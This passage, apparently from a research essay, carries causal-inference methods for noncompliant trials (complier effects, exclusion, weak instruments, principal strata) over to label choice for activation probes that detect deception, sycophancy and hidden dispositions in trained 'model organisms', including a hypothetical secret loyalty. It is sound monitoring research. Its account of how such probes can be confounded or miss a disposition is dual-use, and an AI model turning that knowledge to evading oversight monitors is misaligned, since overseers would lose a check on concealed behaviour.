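The as-treated estimate is twice the complier effect. In the supplement villages, children who did not take vitamin A died at 11 times the rate of those who did, a far larger difference than the vitamin could plausibly explain. They must have been at higher risk already, perhaps because they were poorer, sicker or harder to reach. As-treated analysis groups them with the control children, so their deaths make vitamin A look more effective. Per-protocol analysis drops them from the supplement villages but keeps similar children in the control villages, where nobody can identify them.

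The complier calculation removes those children from the control villages too. Uptake was 80.0%, so randomization implies that about 9,270 of the 11,588 control children were compliers and 2,318 were never-takers. Under exclusion, never-takers died at the same rate in both groups of villages, 14.06 per 1,000, which accounts for about 33 of the 74 control deaths. The other 41 deaths were among compliers, a rate of 4.47 per 1,000. Compliers who took vitamin A died at a rate of 1.24 per 1,000, so the supplement prevented 3.23 deaths per 1,000 compliers. Dividing 2.58 by 0.800 gives the same answer.

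Lee and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a weak initial guess about each rate. Their 90% interval for the complier effect runs from 1.40 to 5.13 deaths prevented per 1,000. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the data don't record which children came from the same village.

### When assignment has an effect of its own

Everything in this calculation depends on exclusion, which Imbens calls the most critical and usually the most controversial of the assumptions. To see what happens when it fails, we can add a direct effect of assignment, δ, to the simple model of a trial:

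Y = βD + δZ + U

Randomization still makes U cancel. The intention-to-treat difference is now β(p1 − p0) + δ, and the ratio becomes

β + δ / (p1 − p0)

The ratio magnifies any direct effect, and more so when uptake differs less between the arms. It multiplies δ by 1.25 in the vitamin A trial and by 8.4 in the flu trial. Suppose that doctors who received the letter also told their patients to avoid crowds, and that this advice alone reduced hospital visits by 1.5 percentage points. The estimated effect of the vaccine would then include a reduction of 12.5 points even if the vaccine did nothing. A larger trial would not reduce this error.

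Imbens suggests judging exclusion separately for each stratum. Always-takers in the flu trial were probably high-risk patients, and a doctor who read the letter might well have given them extra advice. Never-takers were probably patients whose doctors saw little danger, so the letter may have changed nothing for them. The Vietnam War draft lottery served as an instrument for military service. Some men who were fit but unwilling to serve stayed in education or left the country to avoid the draft, so a bad lottery number could change their later earnings without making them soldiers.

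The vitamin A trial may also violate the exclusion restriction, because never-takers in the supplement villages lived among children who had taken the supplement and would have benefited if vitamin A reduced the spread of infection. If assignment directly affects only never-takers, the ratio equals the complier effect plus the never-taker effect multiplied by π_n/π_c. This multiplier is 0.25 in Aceh, so preventing one death per 1,000 among never-takers would inflate the estimated complier effect by 0.25 per 1,000.

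Exclusion also fails when D is a crude record of the treatment. *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (Nguyen, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of programmes that count people as compliers only if they attend a minimum number of sessions, even though someone who falls just short has still received part of the treatment. Papazoglou and colleagues simulated trials modelled on the study of breathing machines in pregnancy. The ratio gave an unbiased estimate of the complier effect in every scenario where patients either used the machine or did not, but it was sometimes more biased than a per-protocol analysis when patients could use the machine partially.

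The data can occasionally expose a violation of exclusion. Always-takers are equally common in both arms of the flu trial, and the letter adds vaccinated compliers. The share of patients who were both vaccinated and hospitalized should therefore be at least as high with the letter as without it, but it was 2.11% with the letter and 2.16% without. Taken literally, these figures imply that vaccinated compliers had a hospitalization rate slightly below zero. The gap is small enough to be chance. Passing such a test would not prove that exclusion holds.

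### Weak instruments

Low uptake makes the estimated complier effect imprecise even when exclusion holds exactly, because dividing by p1 − p0 magnifies sampling error. In the flu trial, the standard error rose from 1.1 points for the intention-to-treat difference to 9.0 points for the complier effect. If the difference in uptake is so small that chance could account for much of it, the instrument is weak, and the ratio may also be biased.

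In the model without a direct effect, the ratio equals β + ΔU/ΔD, where Δ is the difference between the arms' averages. Randomization makes ΔU zero on average, but never exactly zero in a particular trial. If the letters had no influence on vaccination, one arm would still contain slightly more vaccinated patients by chance, and with them more of whatever leads people to get vaccinated, such as poor health. ΔU would then tend to move with ΔD in the proportion E[U | D = 1] − E[U | D = 0], which is the confounding term from the as-treated comparison. The ratio would therefore scatter around the as-treated result instead of β.

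John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker demonstrated this danger in 1995. A well-known study had estimated the effect of schooling on earnings by using people's quarter of birth as an instrument for how long they stayed in school. Bound and his colleagues replaced the real quarters of birth with random numbers, which can't affect anyone's schooling. The method still produced plausible estimates, and the standard errors didn't reveal a problem.

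Researchers now check an instrument's strength with the F statistic, which for a single instrument is the squared ratio of the uptake difference to its standard error. A rule of thumb from Douglas Staiger and James Stock's 1997 work is that F should be at least 10. In 2022, David Lee, Justin McCrary and others calculated that F must be at least about 105 to guarantee that the usual 95% interval is accurate. The flu trial's F is about 55, and the vitamin A trial's is in the tens of thousands.

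An older method, published by Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin in 1949, avoids dividing by the uptake difference. For each candidate effect b, the analyst subtracts bD from every patient's outcome and checks whether the two arms still differ by more than chance would allow. The interval contains every b that leaves no such difference. For the flu trial, it runs from 31.8 points fewer hospitalizations to 4.9 points more, close to the usual interval of 30.1 fewer to 5.1 more. The trial's main statistical problem is therefore imprecision rather than bias from a weak instrument.

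### Strata as baseline traits

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Rubin extended the four strata to any event that follows assignment, including relapse, death or finding a job. They group patients by the pair D(1) and D(0). Assignment determines which of the two values we see but does not change the pair. A patient's stratum therefore behaves like age or sex at the start of the trial, and randomization balances it between the arms.

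An effect of assignment is dissociative when it occurs in a stratum where assignment does not change whether the treatment is taken, as with never-takers and always-takers. An effect among compliers or defiers is associative. A dissociative effect on never-takers is a direct effect, since it can't have come through the treatment. An associative effect on compliers may combine the treatment's effect with a direct one, and the definition alone does not separate them.

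*Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* applies the distinction outside compliance, to an American air-quality rule that required counties with too much fine-particle pollution to draw up plans to reduce it. The study places counties where the rule lowered pollution in an associative stratum. If the rule also reduced deaths in counties where it did not change pollution, it must have done so in some other way.

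Principal strata are hardest to avoid when some patients die before anyone can measure the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a trial of 861 patients with severe lung injury, some of whom received smaller breaths from their ventilators than was then usual. The smaller breaths raised survival from 64.6% to 74.7%. Among survivors, only 16.8% of those given smaller breaths could breathe unaided by day 28, compared with 21.3% of those on the traditional setting. But about 10% of patients survived only because of the smaller breaths, and they may have been the weakest, so this difference doesn't establish that smaller breaths slow recovery. A fair comparison covers only patients who would have survived on either setting. The exclusion restriction can't be used to estimate the effect on those patients, because it would assume that the effect is zero.

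We can still put bounds on the answer. The rate among the patients who would have survived anyway was between 3.7%, if all of the extra survivors could breathe unaided, and 19.4%, if none could. Smaller breaths therefore reduced the rate from 21.3% by between 1.9 and 17.6 percentage points, but after allowing for sampling error, the data are also compatible with no reduction.

### Principal scores and bounds

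If exclusion is doubtful, investigators can try to work out which control patients would have taken the treatment. The main alternative assumption is principal ignorability. For a trial in which the control arm has no access to treatment, this means that compliers and never-takers with the same recorded characteristics X would have the same average outcome if assigned to the control arm:

E[Y(0) | D(1) = 1, X] = E[Y(0) | D(1) = 0, X]

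Here Y(0) is the outcome under assignment to control. The investigators first use the treatment arm to estimate the principal score, π(X) = P(D = 1 | Z = 1, X), which is the probability that a patient with characteristics X is a complier. They then weight each control patient by that score. If 80% of similar patients in the treatment arm took the treatment, a control patient counts as 0.8 of a complier and 0.2 of a never-taker. With π as the overall share of compliers, the estimate is

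complier effect = E[Y | Z = 1, D = 1] − E[π(X)Y | Z = 0] / π

A similar formula gives the effect of assignment on never-takers, which no longer has to be zero. The method assumes that X captures everything that influences both compliance and the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the JOBS II trial, which collected more information than most trials about who would comply. It offered unemployed workers either a week of training or a booklet of job-search tips, and just over half of those assigned to the training attended. The researchers had asked people beforehand how motivated they were to take part in such a course, and motivation is one of the most likely reasons for attending.

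No trial can test principal ignorability directly, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend varying it. One of their methods lets the control outcomes of compliers and never-takers differ by a chosen ratio. We can apply the simplest version to the vitamin A trial, using no recorded characteristics. The control villages' overall death rate is fixed at 6.39 per 1,000, so each ratio determines both effects:

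| Never-takers' death rate in control villages, relative to compliers' | Deaths prevented per 1,000 compliers | Change in deaths per 1,000 never-takers from living in a supplement village |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.15 | +7.67 |
| 2 | 4.08 | +3.41 |
| 3.15 | 3.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | −3.68 |

A ratio of 1 corresponds to principal ignorability with no covariates, and it reproduces the per-protocol estimate. It also implies that offering children vitamin A killed almost 8 in every 1,000 of those who didn't take it. The exclusion restriction corresponds to a ratio of 3.15, which is much easier to believe.

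Lee and colleagues also dropped the exclusion restriction and estimated both effects from the data as far as possible. Their 90% interval for the complier effect widened to between 0.36 deaths caused and 6.08 prevented per 1,000. They still conclude that vitamin A helped compliers, because harm would require a strange combination of effects. Never-takers in the control villages would have to have died at a rate of more than 27 per 1,000, and living in a supplement village without taking the supplement would have to have roughly halved their risk.

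When both principal ignorability and exclusion are doubtful, we can still calculate the most extreme effects that the counts allow. The 74 control deaths might all have occurred among never-takers, or all among compliers. The complier effect therefore lies between 1.24 deaths caused and 6.74 prevented per 1,000, before allowing for sampling error, so the data alone do not settle whether vitamin A helped.

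Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived bounds for a different quantity, the average effect if everyone took the treatment. They still assume randomization and exclusion but, as *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) explains, nothing about how compliance relates to patients' response. *Causal Bounds and Instruments* (2012) reports that in the Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, which tested a cholesterol-lowering drug, their method puts the average effect on the probability of a good response between 0.392 and 0.78. The range is wide, but it excludes an average effect of zero.

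The same approach gives much less information about vitamin A. Nobody observed what happens when a never-taker takes the supplement, so in principle it could save or kill all of them. The average effect on all children could therefore be anywhere from 5.4 deaths prevented to 194.6 deaths caused per 1,000. The upper figure is absurd, but only outside knowledge about vitamin A rules it out.

Using recorded characteristics to identify compliers can also make an estimate worse when people in both arms can depart from their assignment. Zigler and Belin (2011), in *The Potential for Bias in Principal Causal Effect Estimation*, studied a trial of two treatments for broken jaws in which surgeons could overrule either assignment and tended to reserve the more aggressive treatment for severe injuries. Never-takers therefore had milder injuries than average, and always-takers had worse ones. Using severity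 to remove never-takers from the control arm leaves the more severe cases there, while using it to remove always-takers from the treatment arm leaves the milder ones. The supposed compliers in the two arms may then not be comparable, and the aggressive treatment could look better than it is.

### Whether the complier effect is worth knowing

Even a perfect estimate of the complier effect would describe only some of the patients, and investigators often can't say which ones. The effect is also called the local average treatment effect, or LATE, and the economist Angus Deaton wrote in 2010, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". Pearl objected in 2011 that researchers had wanted the average effect on everyone, found that they couldn't estimate it, and switched to compliers. He complained that most researchers didn't say whether they were interested in compliers or had chosen them for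 mathematical convenience.

Imbens largely accepts this account of how the switch happened. He concedes that nobody would choose people who respond to a letter to their doctor as a group of special interest. His defence, first set out in 2010, is that noncompliance has already ruled out the ideal study. He argues that if a trial had enrolled only men, investigators should report the effect on men and acknowledge that they don't know the effect on women, rather than discard the result. He admits that this comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since we can tell who is a man but often can't tell who is a complier. He recommends publishing the complier effect alongside bounds for the whole population, because two trials can have identical bounds even when only one has good evidence that the treatment helped anybody.

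A deeper objection to principal strata in general is that they are unknown subsets of the population, a point for which *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* cites several statisticians, including Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez. A stratum may be very small, or empty, in which case an effect within it is a poor guide to any decision. Estimating the effect can also require assumptions that link a patient's outcome under one assignment to the same patient's behaviour under the other. No experiment can observe both, so none can disprove such an assumption.

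Bornkamp and colleagues reply that doctors and regulators ask about principal strata anyway, often without realizing it. The drug siponimod slows disability in multiple sclerosis and also prevents relapses. Regulators may reasonably ask whether it helps patients who would have had no relapses on either treatment, rather than everyone who happened to be relapse-free in the trial. Bornkamp and colleagues agree that most of the assumptions needed to answer this question are unverifiable, and they usually see such analyses as a supplement to a trial's main result.

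Some strata can also be observed by the time a decision depends on them. Canakinumab reduces inflammation to prevent heart attacks, and a blood test after three months shows whether a patient's inflammation has fallen. A doctor deciding whether to continue the drug wants to know how much it benefits patients whose inflammation responded as this patient's did. The doctor doesn't need to know how the patient would have responded to placebo, but the investigators who estimate the benefit still have to find comparable patients in the placebo arm.

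A subgroup effect can also explain a disappointing overall result. *Transportability of Principal Causal Effects* (Clark, Rott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a programme that coordinated care for unusually frequent users of American health services. The trial's main estimate showed no effect, but a later analysis found clear effects among patients who were likely to engage with the programme. Knowing that they had been offered extra help might have changed patients' behaviour directly, so Clark and colleagues prefer principal ignorability to exclusion. They also warn that compliers elsewhere may differ from those in the trial and benefit more or less.

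How much this matters depends on what the investigators can observe. In Aceh, they could see which children in the supplement villages took vitamin A and could describe them to officials planning a similar programme. In the flu trial, they could not identify any individual patient who was vaccinated because of the letter. A different letter might have persuaded different patients, and the complier effect would have described a different group.

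## What each label teaches a detector

A probe learns by comparing positive examples with negative ones, so choosing its labels is like choosing which patients to compare in a trial. Any average difference between the two groups can end up in the probe's weights, whether or not the behaviour caused it. In the derivation below, which is our own, we therefore use the trial formulas to work out what a probe learns from each label.

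### The probe as an intention-to-treat effect

The difference-of-means probe is the easiest to analyse. A researcher averages the activations of the positive and negative examples separately, then subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new transcript by how far its activations lie along that direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method to look for the direction along which language models represent whether a statement is true.

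Let A be the activations for one transcript, and suppose that

A = U + βD + δZ

This is the trial model with a direct effect of assignment, except that A, U, β and δ are now vectors, with one number per activation. β is the shift that the behaviour causes. δ is the installation trace, the change that the instruction or training causes even when the behaviour does not appear. U is everything else, such as the topic of the conversation.

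If the organism and the control answer the same prompts, U has the same average in both groups and cancels. A difference-of-means probe that learns from installed labels therefore points along

E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0] = (p1 − p0)β + δ

This is the intention-to-treat effect of installation on the activations. To keep the formulas short, suppose the control never shows the behaviour, so p0 is zero. If we write p for p1, the direction is pβ + δ.

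If the exclusion restriction holds, there is no trace and the direction is pβ. Rare expression shortens this vector but does not change its direction. The probe can learn the right direction even if nine tenths of its positive examples do not contain the behaviour, because those examples resemble the controls and only dilute the difference. As in a diluted trial, however, the probe needs about 1/p² times as many transcripts to match its precision at full expression, or 100 times as many at p = 0.1.

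If there is a trace, collecting more data does not help. As p falls and expression becomes rarer, the behaviour's contribution shrinks but the trace's does not, so the direction turns towards the trace until, at p = 0, the probe has learned only the trace.

Some standard training data are at that limit. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on instruction pairs made from 306 true facts, using a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In each pair, one system prompt instructs the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. The assistant's reply breaks off before the end, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Neither version contains anything false, so D = 0 throughout and the probe's direction is δ.

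Apollo's researchers meant this difference to capture the model's intention to finish the sentence deceptively, and it may do so. But it also contains any other effect of a prompt that tells the model it is a deceptive assistant. Bajwa and Poesio exclude the system prompt's activations because the word "deceptive" would give the label away. The prompt still influences the activations they use, because a language model's activations for the reply depend on all the text before it.

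### An example with three axes

Suppose the activations have only three axes, and take these invented sizes as an example. The behaviour shifts the activations by β = (2, 0, 0), and the trace is δ = (0, 0.5, 0). The transcripts in which the organism misbehaves also differ in topic from its other transcripts, which shifts the activations by (0, 0, 1.5). The Italian-food organism, for instance, might show its preference mostly when users ask about dinner rather than breakfast. An ideal probe for the behaviour would point along the first axis, so we can judge each probe by its angle from that axis.

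On matched prompts at p = 0.1, installed labels give the probe a direction of (0.2, 0.5, 0), which is 68 degrees from the behaviour's axis. At p = 0.9 the direction is (1.8, 0.5, 0), about 16 degrees from that axis. The angle is 45 degrees at p = 0.25, because the trace is a quarter as long as the behaviour's shift. Below p = 0.25, the probe responds more to a step along the trace axis than to an equal step along the behaviour's axis.

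Dividing by p, as the complier formula does, gives (2, 5, 0) instead of (0.2, 0.5, 0). The new vector is ten times as long but points the same way. This correction for dilution is useful in a trial, where investigators want to know how large an effect is. It doesn't change how a probe ranks transcripts, because the ranking doesn't depend on the vector's length.

Now suppose that a judge reads the organism's transcripts and labels them by realized behaviour. The probe points along

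β + E[U | D = 1, Z = 1] − E[U | D = 0, Z = 1] = (2, 0, 1.5)

The trace is absent because both groups come from the organism, but the confounding term from the as-treated comparison is now present and turns the probe 37 degrees away from the behaviour direction. The behaviour raises this probe's score by 2 × 2 = 4, and the change of topic raises it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so an innocent answer about dinner gets more than half the increase that the behaviour would produce.

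A researcher could also include control transcripts among the negatives, or use them as the only negatives. The table gives the result of each choice when the organism and the control supply equal numbers of transcripts. The last two rows use pairs of transcripts, a method explained below.

| Positives and negatives | Direction at p = 0.1 | Angle at p = 0.1 | Angle at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed: organism against control | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | 68° | 16° |
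| Realized: within the organism | (2, 0, 1.5) | 37° | 37° |
| Realized: organism and control pooled | (2, 0.26, 1.42) | 36° | 15° |
| Expressed transcripts against control | (2, 0.5, 1.35) | 36° | 15° |
| Paired prompts | (2, 0.5, 0) | 14° | 14° |
| Paired prompts, trace subtracted | (2, 0, 0) | 0° | 0° |

Controls hardly change the result for realized labels at p = 0.1, but they help considerably at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9 the controls answer mostly the same kinds of prompt as the expressed transcripts, so differences in topic largely cancel out and only the small trace remains.

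If the background variation in activations is the same in every direction, the gap in score between transcripts with and without the behaviour, measured in standard deviations, is the best achievable gap multiplied by the cosine of the probe's angle from the best direction. A probe 14 degrees off keeps 97% of the best gap, one 37 degrees off keeps 80%, and one 68 degrees off keeps 37%.

Realized labels have the advantage in this example, but only because we chose a small trace and a moderate difference in topic. They also leave few positives when expression is rare, only about 45 for the Italian-food organism. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with probes for spam and honesty. With one to ten positives, adding many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each. Adding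 positives generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although too many generated examples made the probes worse. When behaviour is rare, realized labels still need fewer transcripts than installed labels. The number required grows roughly with 1/p instead of 1/p², because silent transcripts no longer dilute the positives.

Careful construction of the data can keep realized labels from tracking topic. Bajwa and Poesio use a dataset in which sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. In one example, a professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany. One reply agrees and the other correctly says Kyrgyzstan, so both have the same topic. In 29% of the negative examples, the user is right and the assistant agrees, which penalizes a probe that has learned to recognize agreement alone. But the dataset supplies the replies, so a researcher studying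 what an organism writes itself has to balance the topics another way.

### Running each prompt through both models

One way is to run every prompt through both the organism and the control, keep the prompts on which only the organism misbehaves, and subtract the control's average activations on those prompts from the organism's. Both averages cover the same prompts, so the topic cancels. Every remaining organism transcript contains the behaviour, so the organism's average isn't diluted. The result is β + δ = (2, 0.5, 0), which is 14 degrees off at any expression rate.

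In principal-strata terms, these prompts are compliers. Trial investigators can't select compliers this way, because they see each patient under only one assignment. Ding and Li (2017), in *Causal Inference*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Giving a patient both treatments in turn doesn't solve it, because the patient is older when the second begins and the first may have had lasting effects.

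Researchers can copy a model, train one copy, and give the same prompt to both without either run affecting the other. They can then see which stratum each prompt belongs to, without the assumption of principal ignorability that Nguyen and colleagues had to make. They can also check monotonicity by counting the prompts on which only the control misbehaves.

The Italian-food organism showed its preference on about 45 of 435 prompts, and the untrained model did so on about 12. Depending on how much the two sets overlap, 33 to 45 prompts are compliers and at least 378 are never-takers. A probe trained on so few compliers would normally be noisy, but pairing also reduces the noise. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains that taking differences within pairs shrinks the variation in every direction except the one that separates the two members, and in the ideal case removes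 that variation entirely.

We can also remove the trace using the never-taker prompts. Neither model misbehaves on them, so the average difference between the organism and the control is δ = (0, 0.5, 0). Subtracting this from the complier difference leaves (2, 0, 0), which is the shift from the behaviour alone.

This last step assumes that the trace is the same on both kinds of prompt, which may not be true. Training on conversations about food could change the activations more on prompts that resemble the training data, and the behaviour is also most likely on those prompts. If the trace were (0, 0.8, 0) on complier prompts and (0, 0.4, 0) on never-taker prompts, the subtraction would leave (2, 0.4, 0), which is 11 degrees from the correct direction. Mistakes by the judge are less of a problem. If the judge overlooks some Italian recommendations, the never-taker difference will contain a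 little of β. Subtracting it will shorten the result without changing its direction, provided that the overlooked cases shift the activations in the same direction as the rest.

A more serious problem is that δ can come either from an artefact, such as a change in style that any further training would produce, or from a disposition that the model has but did not act on. For example, a model with a secret loyalty to a foreign state might represent that loyalty while answering a question about gardening. The subtraction removes both. That is right for an operator who wants to know whether the behaviour has occurred, but someone deciding whether to release the model would lose what might be the only evidence of the loyalty in ordinary transcripts.

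A better control can partly separate the two sources. Kane and colleagues compared their model that omits safety warnings with one they had trained to always give them. Effects common to both kinds of training then cancel, while a disposition to omit warnings should remain. The difference would still include any effects specific to training a model to always warn.

### What random sampling does to the pairs

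The pairing works cleanly only if a model always gives the same response to the same prompt. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of likely ones, so a prompt that produces the behaviour on one run may not do so on the next. If the organism has a 10% chance of recommending Italian food on every prompt, no prompt is permanently a complier or a never-taker, but a single run would put about 90% of them in the never-taker group by chance.

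Selecting responses by a chance outcome also reintroduces confounding. Suppose the organism's responses vary in length and longer ones have more chances to mention an Italian dish. The selected responses will then be longer than average, but the control's responses to the same prompts will not, so the two sets will also differ in length even though their prompts match perfectly.

Bajwa and Poesio use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token, so repeated runs give the same results. Each prompt therefore stays in the same stratum, but only under greedy decoding. A behaviour with a 10% chance on every prompt might never appear, because the most likely response is always an ordinary one. Sampling with a fixed random seed is also repeatable, but a different seed would put different prompts in each stratum.

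Alternatively, researchers can sample many responses to each prompt from the organism and, when only some contain the behaviour, compare those with the rest. Both groups come from the same model and prompt, so the topic and the trace don't differ between them. Accidental differences such as length remain, and the comparison is impossible for prompts on which the organism always or never misbehaves.

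### How logistic probes differ

Many deception probes use logistic regression instead of a difference of means, but the labels enter the calculation in much the same way. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini et al., 2016) shows that for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss, wrong labels affect training only through the label-weighted average of the inputs. Relabelling a fixed set of transcripts from D to Z therefore changes a logistic probe only by changing that average.

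Probes differ in how they use the average. Logistic regression also accounts for how much the activations vary within each class, and gives more weight to directions in which they vary little. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same pattern of variation in both classes, its direction is Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary along each axis and how their values on different axes vary together. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method of separating two groups, uses the same formula.

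In the three-axis example, a consistent trace does more harm with logistic regression than with the difference of means. Suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the behaviour and topic axes but 0.5 along the trace axis. At p = 0.1 with installed labels, the logistic direction is about 85 degrees from the behaviour, compared with 68 for the difference of means. But topics may vary widely within each class, and logistic regression then gives them less weight. If the standard deviation along the topic axis were 2, realized labels within the organism would give (2, 0, 0.375) after rescaling, which is 11 degrees from the behaviour instead of 37.

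The two kinds of probe can point in very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested which instruction models follow when the system prompt and the user disagree. Its 2026 experiments found an average absolute cosine of 0.069 between the two directions, or about 86 degrees, yet both separated the classes cleanly. An angle therefore indicates accuracy only when the background variation is similar in all directions. A probe far from β can still work well on data like its training data, where topic and trace accompany the behaviour as usual.

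The difference matters more when the test data are unlike the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical questions in several styles. They performed about equally well except on clinical notes, whose clipped shorthand was furthest from the textbook style of the training data. On those notes, the difference-of-means probe had the higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Marks and Tegmark also found that, in most of their tests, adding the difference-of-means direction to a model's activations changed its judgements of truth more effectively than adding the logistic direction.

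Neither method is better for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic probes detected deception and high-stakes situations better, while difference-of-means directions steered the model's output better. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. They attribute part of the reversal to the data rather than the methods.

### When the wrong labels are random

If the aim is to detect realized behaviour, we can treat the installed label as an error-prone copy of D. Across the 870 transcripts from the Italian-food organism and the untrained model, the installed label is wrong for 12 of the 57 that contain the behaviour (21%) and 390 of the 813 that do not (48%). How much these errors harm the detector depends on whether they are random.

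Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed errors that strike at random, with one probability for true positives and another for true negatives. With the Italian-food rates, their formula becomes

P(Z = 1 | A) = 0.48 + 0.31 × P(D = 1 | A)

The right-hand side rises steadily with the probability of the behaviour, so a detector that predicts the installed label perfectly would rank transcripts in the same order as one that predicts the behaviour. Only the threshold would be wrong. A threshold of 0.5 would flag any transcript with more than about a 7% chance of containing the behaviour. Raising the threshold to 0.63 corrects this, as does weighting false flags about 1.7 times as heavily as misses during training.

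Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar result for a problem in molecular biology. They had a list of proteins known to belong in a specialist database and a much larger unsorted collection. Learning from this kind of data is called positive-unlabelled learning. They assumed that every protein that belonged in the database had the same chance c of being on the list. The probability that a protein is on the list is then c times the probability that it belongs in the database, which again preserves the ranking.

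Model organisms fit this scheme with the roles reversed. If p0 is zero, the control transcripts are known to be free of the behaviour, and the organism's transcripts are the unsorted mixture. With equal numbers from each model, c = 1/(2 − p). Elkan and Noto estimate c as the average score a classifier gives to known examples it has not trained on. In principle, a researcher could then estimate the expression rate without a judge, as p = 2 − 1/c, if the behaviour is always recognizable when it occurs.

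A trace would ruin this estimate. If it made every organism transcript recognizable, the classifier would classify every control transcript with complete confidence, c would be 1, and the estimated expression rate would be 100%, even for an organism that never misbehaved.

These results describe the best possible detector, and a real one may do worse even when the label errors are random. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that the difference of means keeps its direction when every label has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong. Logistic regression and the hinge loss, another common training objective, have no such guarantee. In a small artificial example that earlier researchers had designed to defeat such methods, with 40% of labels wrong, a classifier using the hinge loss misclassified 42% of test points on average, while one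 based on the difference of means made no errors. Strong regularization, a penalty on large weights, removes most of the problem because it pushes logistic and hinge-loss classifiers towards the difference-of-means direction.

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports a closer parallel to organism and control. It trains classifiers on two sets of handwritten digit images that differ only in their share of positives. When one set contained only positives and the other only negatives, training with the logistic loss gave an AUROC of 0.998. When the shares were 80% and 30%, the AUROC fell to 0.885 with the logistic loss, but a loss designed to withstand wrong labels still reached 0.994. The mixed sets therefore contained nearly all the information needed to rank the images, but training with the logistic loss did not recover it.

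Random label errors can also misplace a detector's threshold. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) shows that when labels are wrong at random, linear discriminant analysis usually fails to reach the lowest possible error rate, however much data it has, unless the two classes are equally common. Here they usually aren't, because misaligned behaviour is usually rare. When both classes vary in the same way, random errors don't change the direction the method finds, so the lasting error comes from the threshold. A user can correct the threshold by checking it against some reliable labels.

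### When the errors depend on the transcript

Errors in installed labels are unlikely to be random. They would be random only if the organism's transcripts without the behaviour looked just like the control's. A trace left by training makes them look different, and the choice of prompts can too. Suppose the organism shows its preference on 90% of dinner prompts and never on breakfast prompts, and the control never shows it. Among transcripts without the behaviour, the organism wrote half of those about breakfast but only 9% of those about dinner. Even if training left no trace, a flexible detector trained on installed labels would therefore give lower scores to dinner transcripts without the behaviour than to breakfast transcripts without it.

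Some errors of this kind are harmless. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the best possible ranking of examples stays the same if labels are wrong most often for the examples that are hardest to classify and some technical conditions hold. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, and it is also a reasonable model of a judge who reads transcripts for realized behaviour and makes most mistakes on borderline cases. The proof assumes a detector flexible enough to represent that ranking, which a linear probe may not be.

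The errors in installed labels can be much worse. Menon and colleagues require the two error probabilities to add up to less than one for every example. This condition fails if the trace makes it obvious which model wrote a transcript. Recognizable organism transcripts all get a positive installed label, which is always wrong when the behaviour is absent and never wrong when it is present. The two probabilities therefore add up to exactly one, and the label carries no information about whether the behaviour occurred.

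Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, calculate how much error this can cause. Their bound depends on the share of examples whose most likely noisy label differs from their most likely true label. With an obvious trace, p = 0.1 and equal numbers of transcripts from each model, these examples are the silent transcripts, which make up 45% of the data. No method that learns only from the installed labels can then guarantee an error rate within 22.5 percentage points of the best possible one, however many transcripts it has. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, likewise find a minimum error that grows in proportion to the noise. Both bounds concern the worst case, and a method can achieve a lower error with extra information, such as a judge's labels for some of the transcripts or the paired prompts.

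Zhu and colleagues conclude that when the usual noisy label agrees with the usual true one, training as if all the labels were correct is close to the best that any method can do. They achieved the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of images with real human labelling errors, by fitting a linear classifier to the features of a fixed neural network. A probe on a language model's activations is the same kind of classifier. The result supports using an imperfect judge's labels without elaborate corrections, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong on each kind of transcript.

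Researchers in positive-unlabelled learning have also come to doubt the assumption of random selection. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) says it seldom holds in practice. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the known examples may be the most obvious ones or the easiest to obtain. They found that allowing for this bias improved classifiers even when they did not know how the examples had been selected.

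*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) restates the assumption as a testable condition, that the known examples have the same distribution as all the true ones. For a model organism, the control's transcripts must look like all the transcripts without the behaviour, including the organism's. Once a judge has labelled the organism's transcripts, a researcher can train a classifier to tell the organism's silent transcripts from the control's clean ones. If the classifier beats chance on new transcripts, the errors in the installed labels are not random. On matched prompts, it could succeed because of a trace or because the silent transcripts cover fewer topics. Restricting the test to prompts on which neither model misbehaves rules out the difference in topics.

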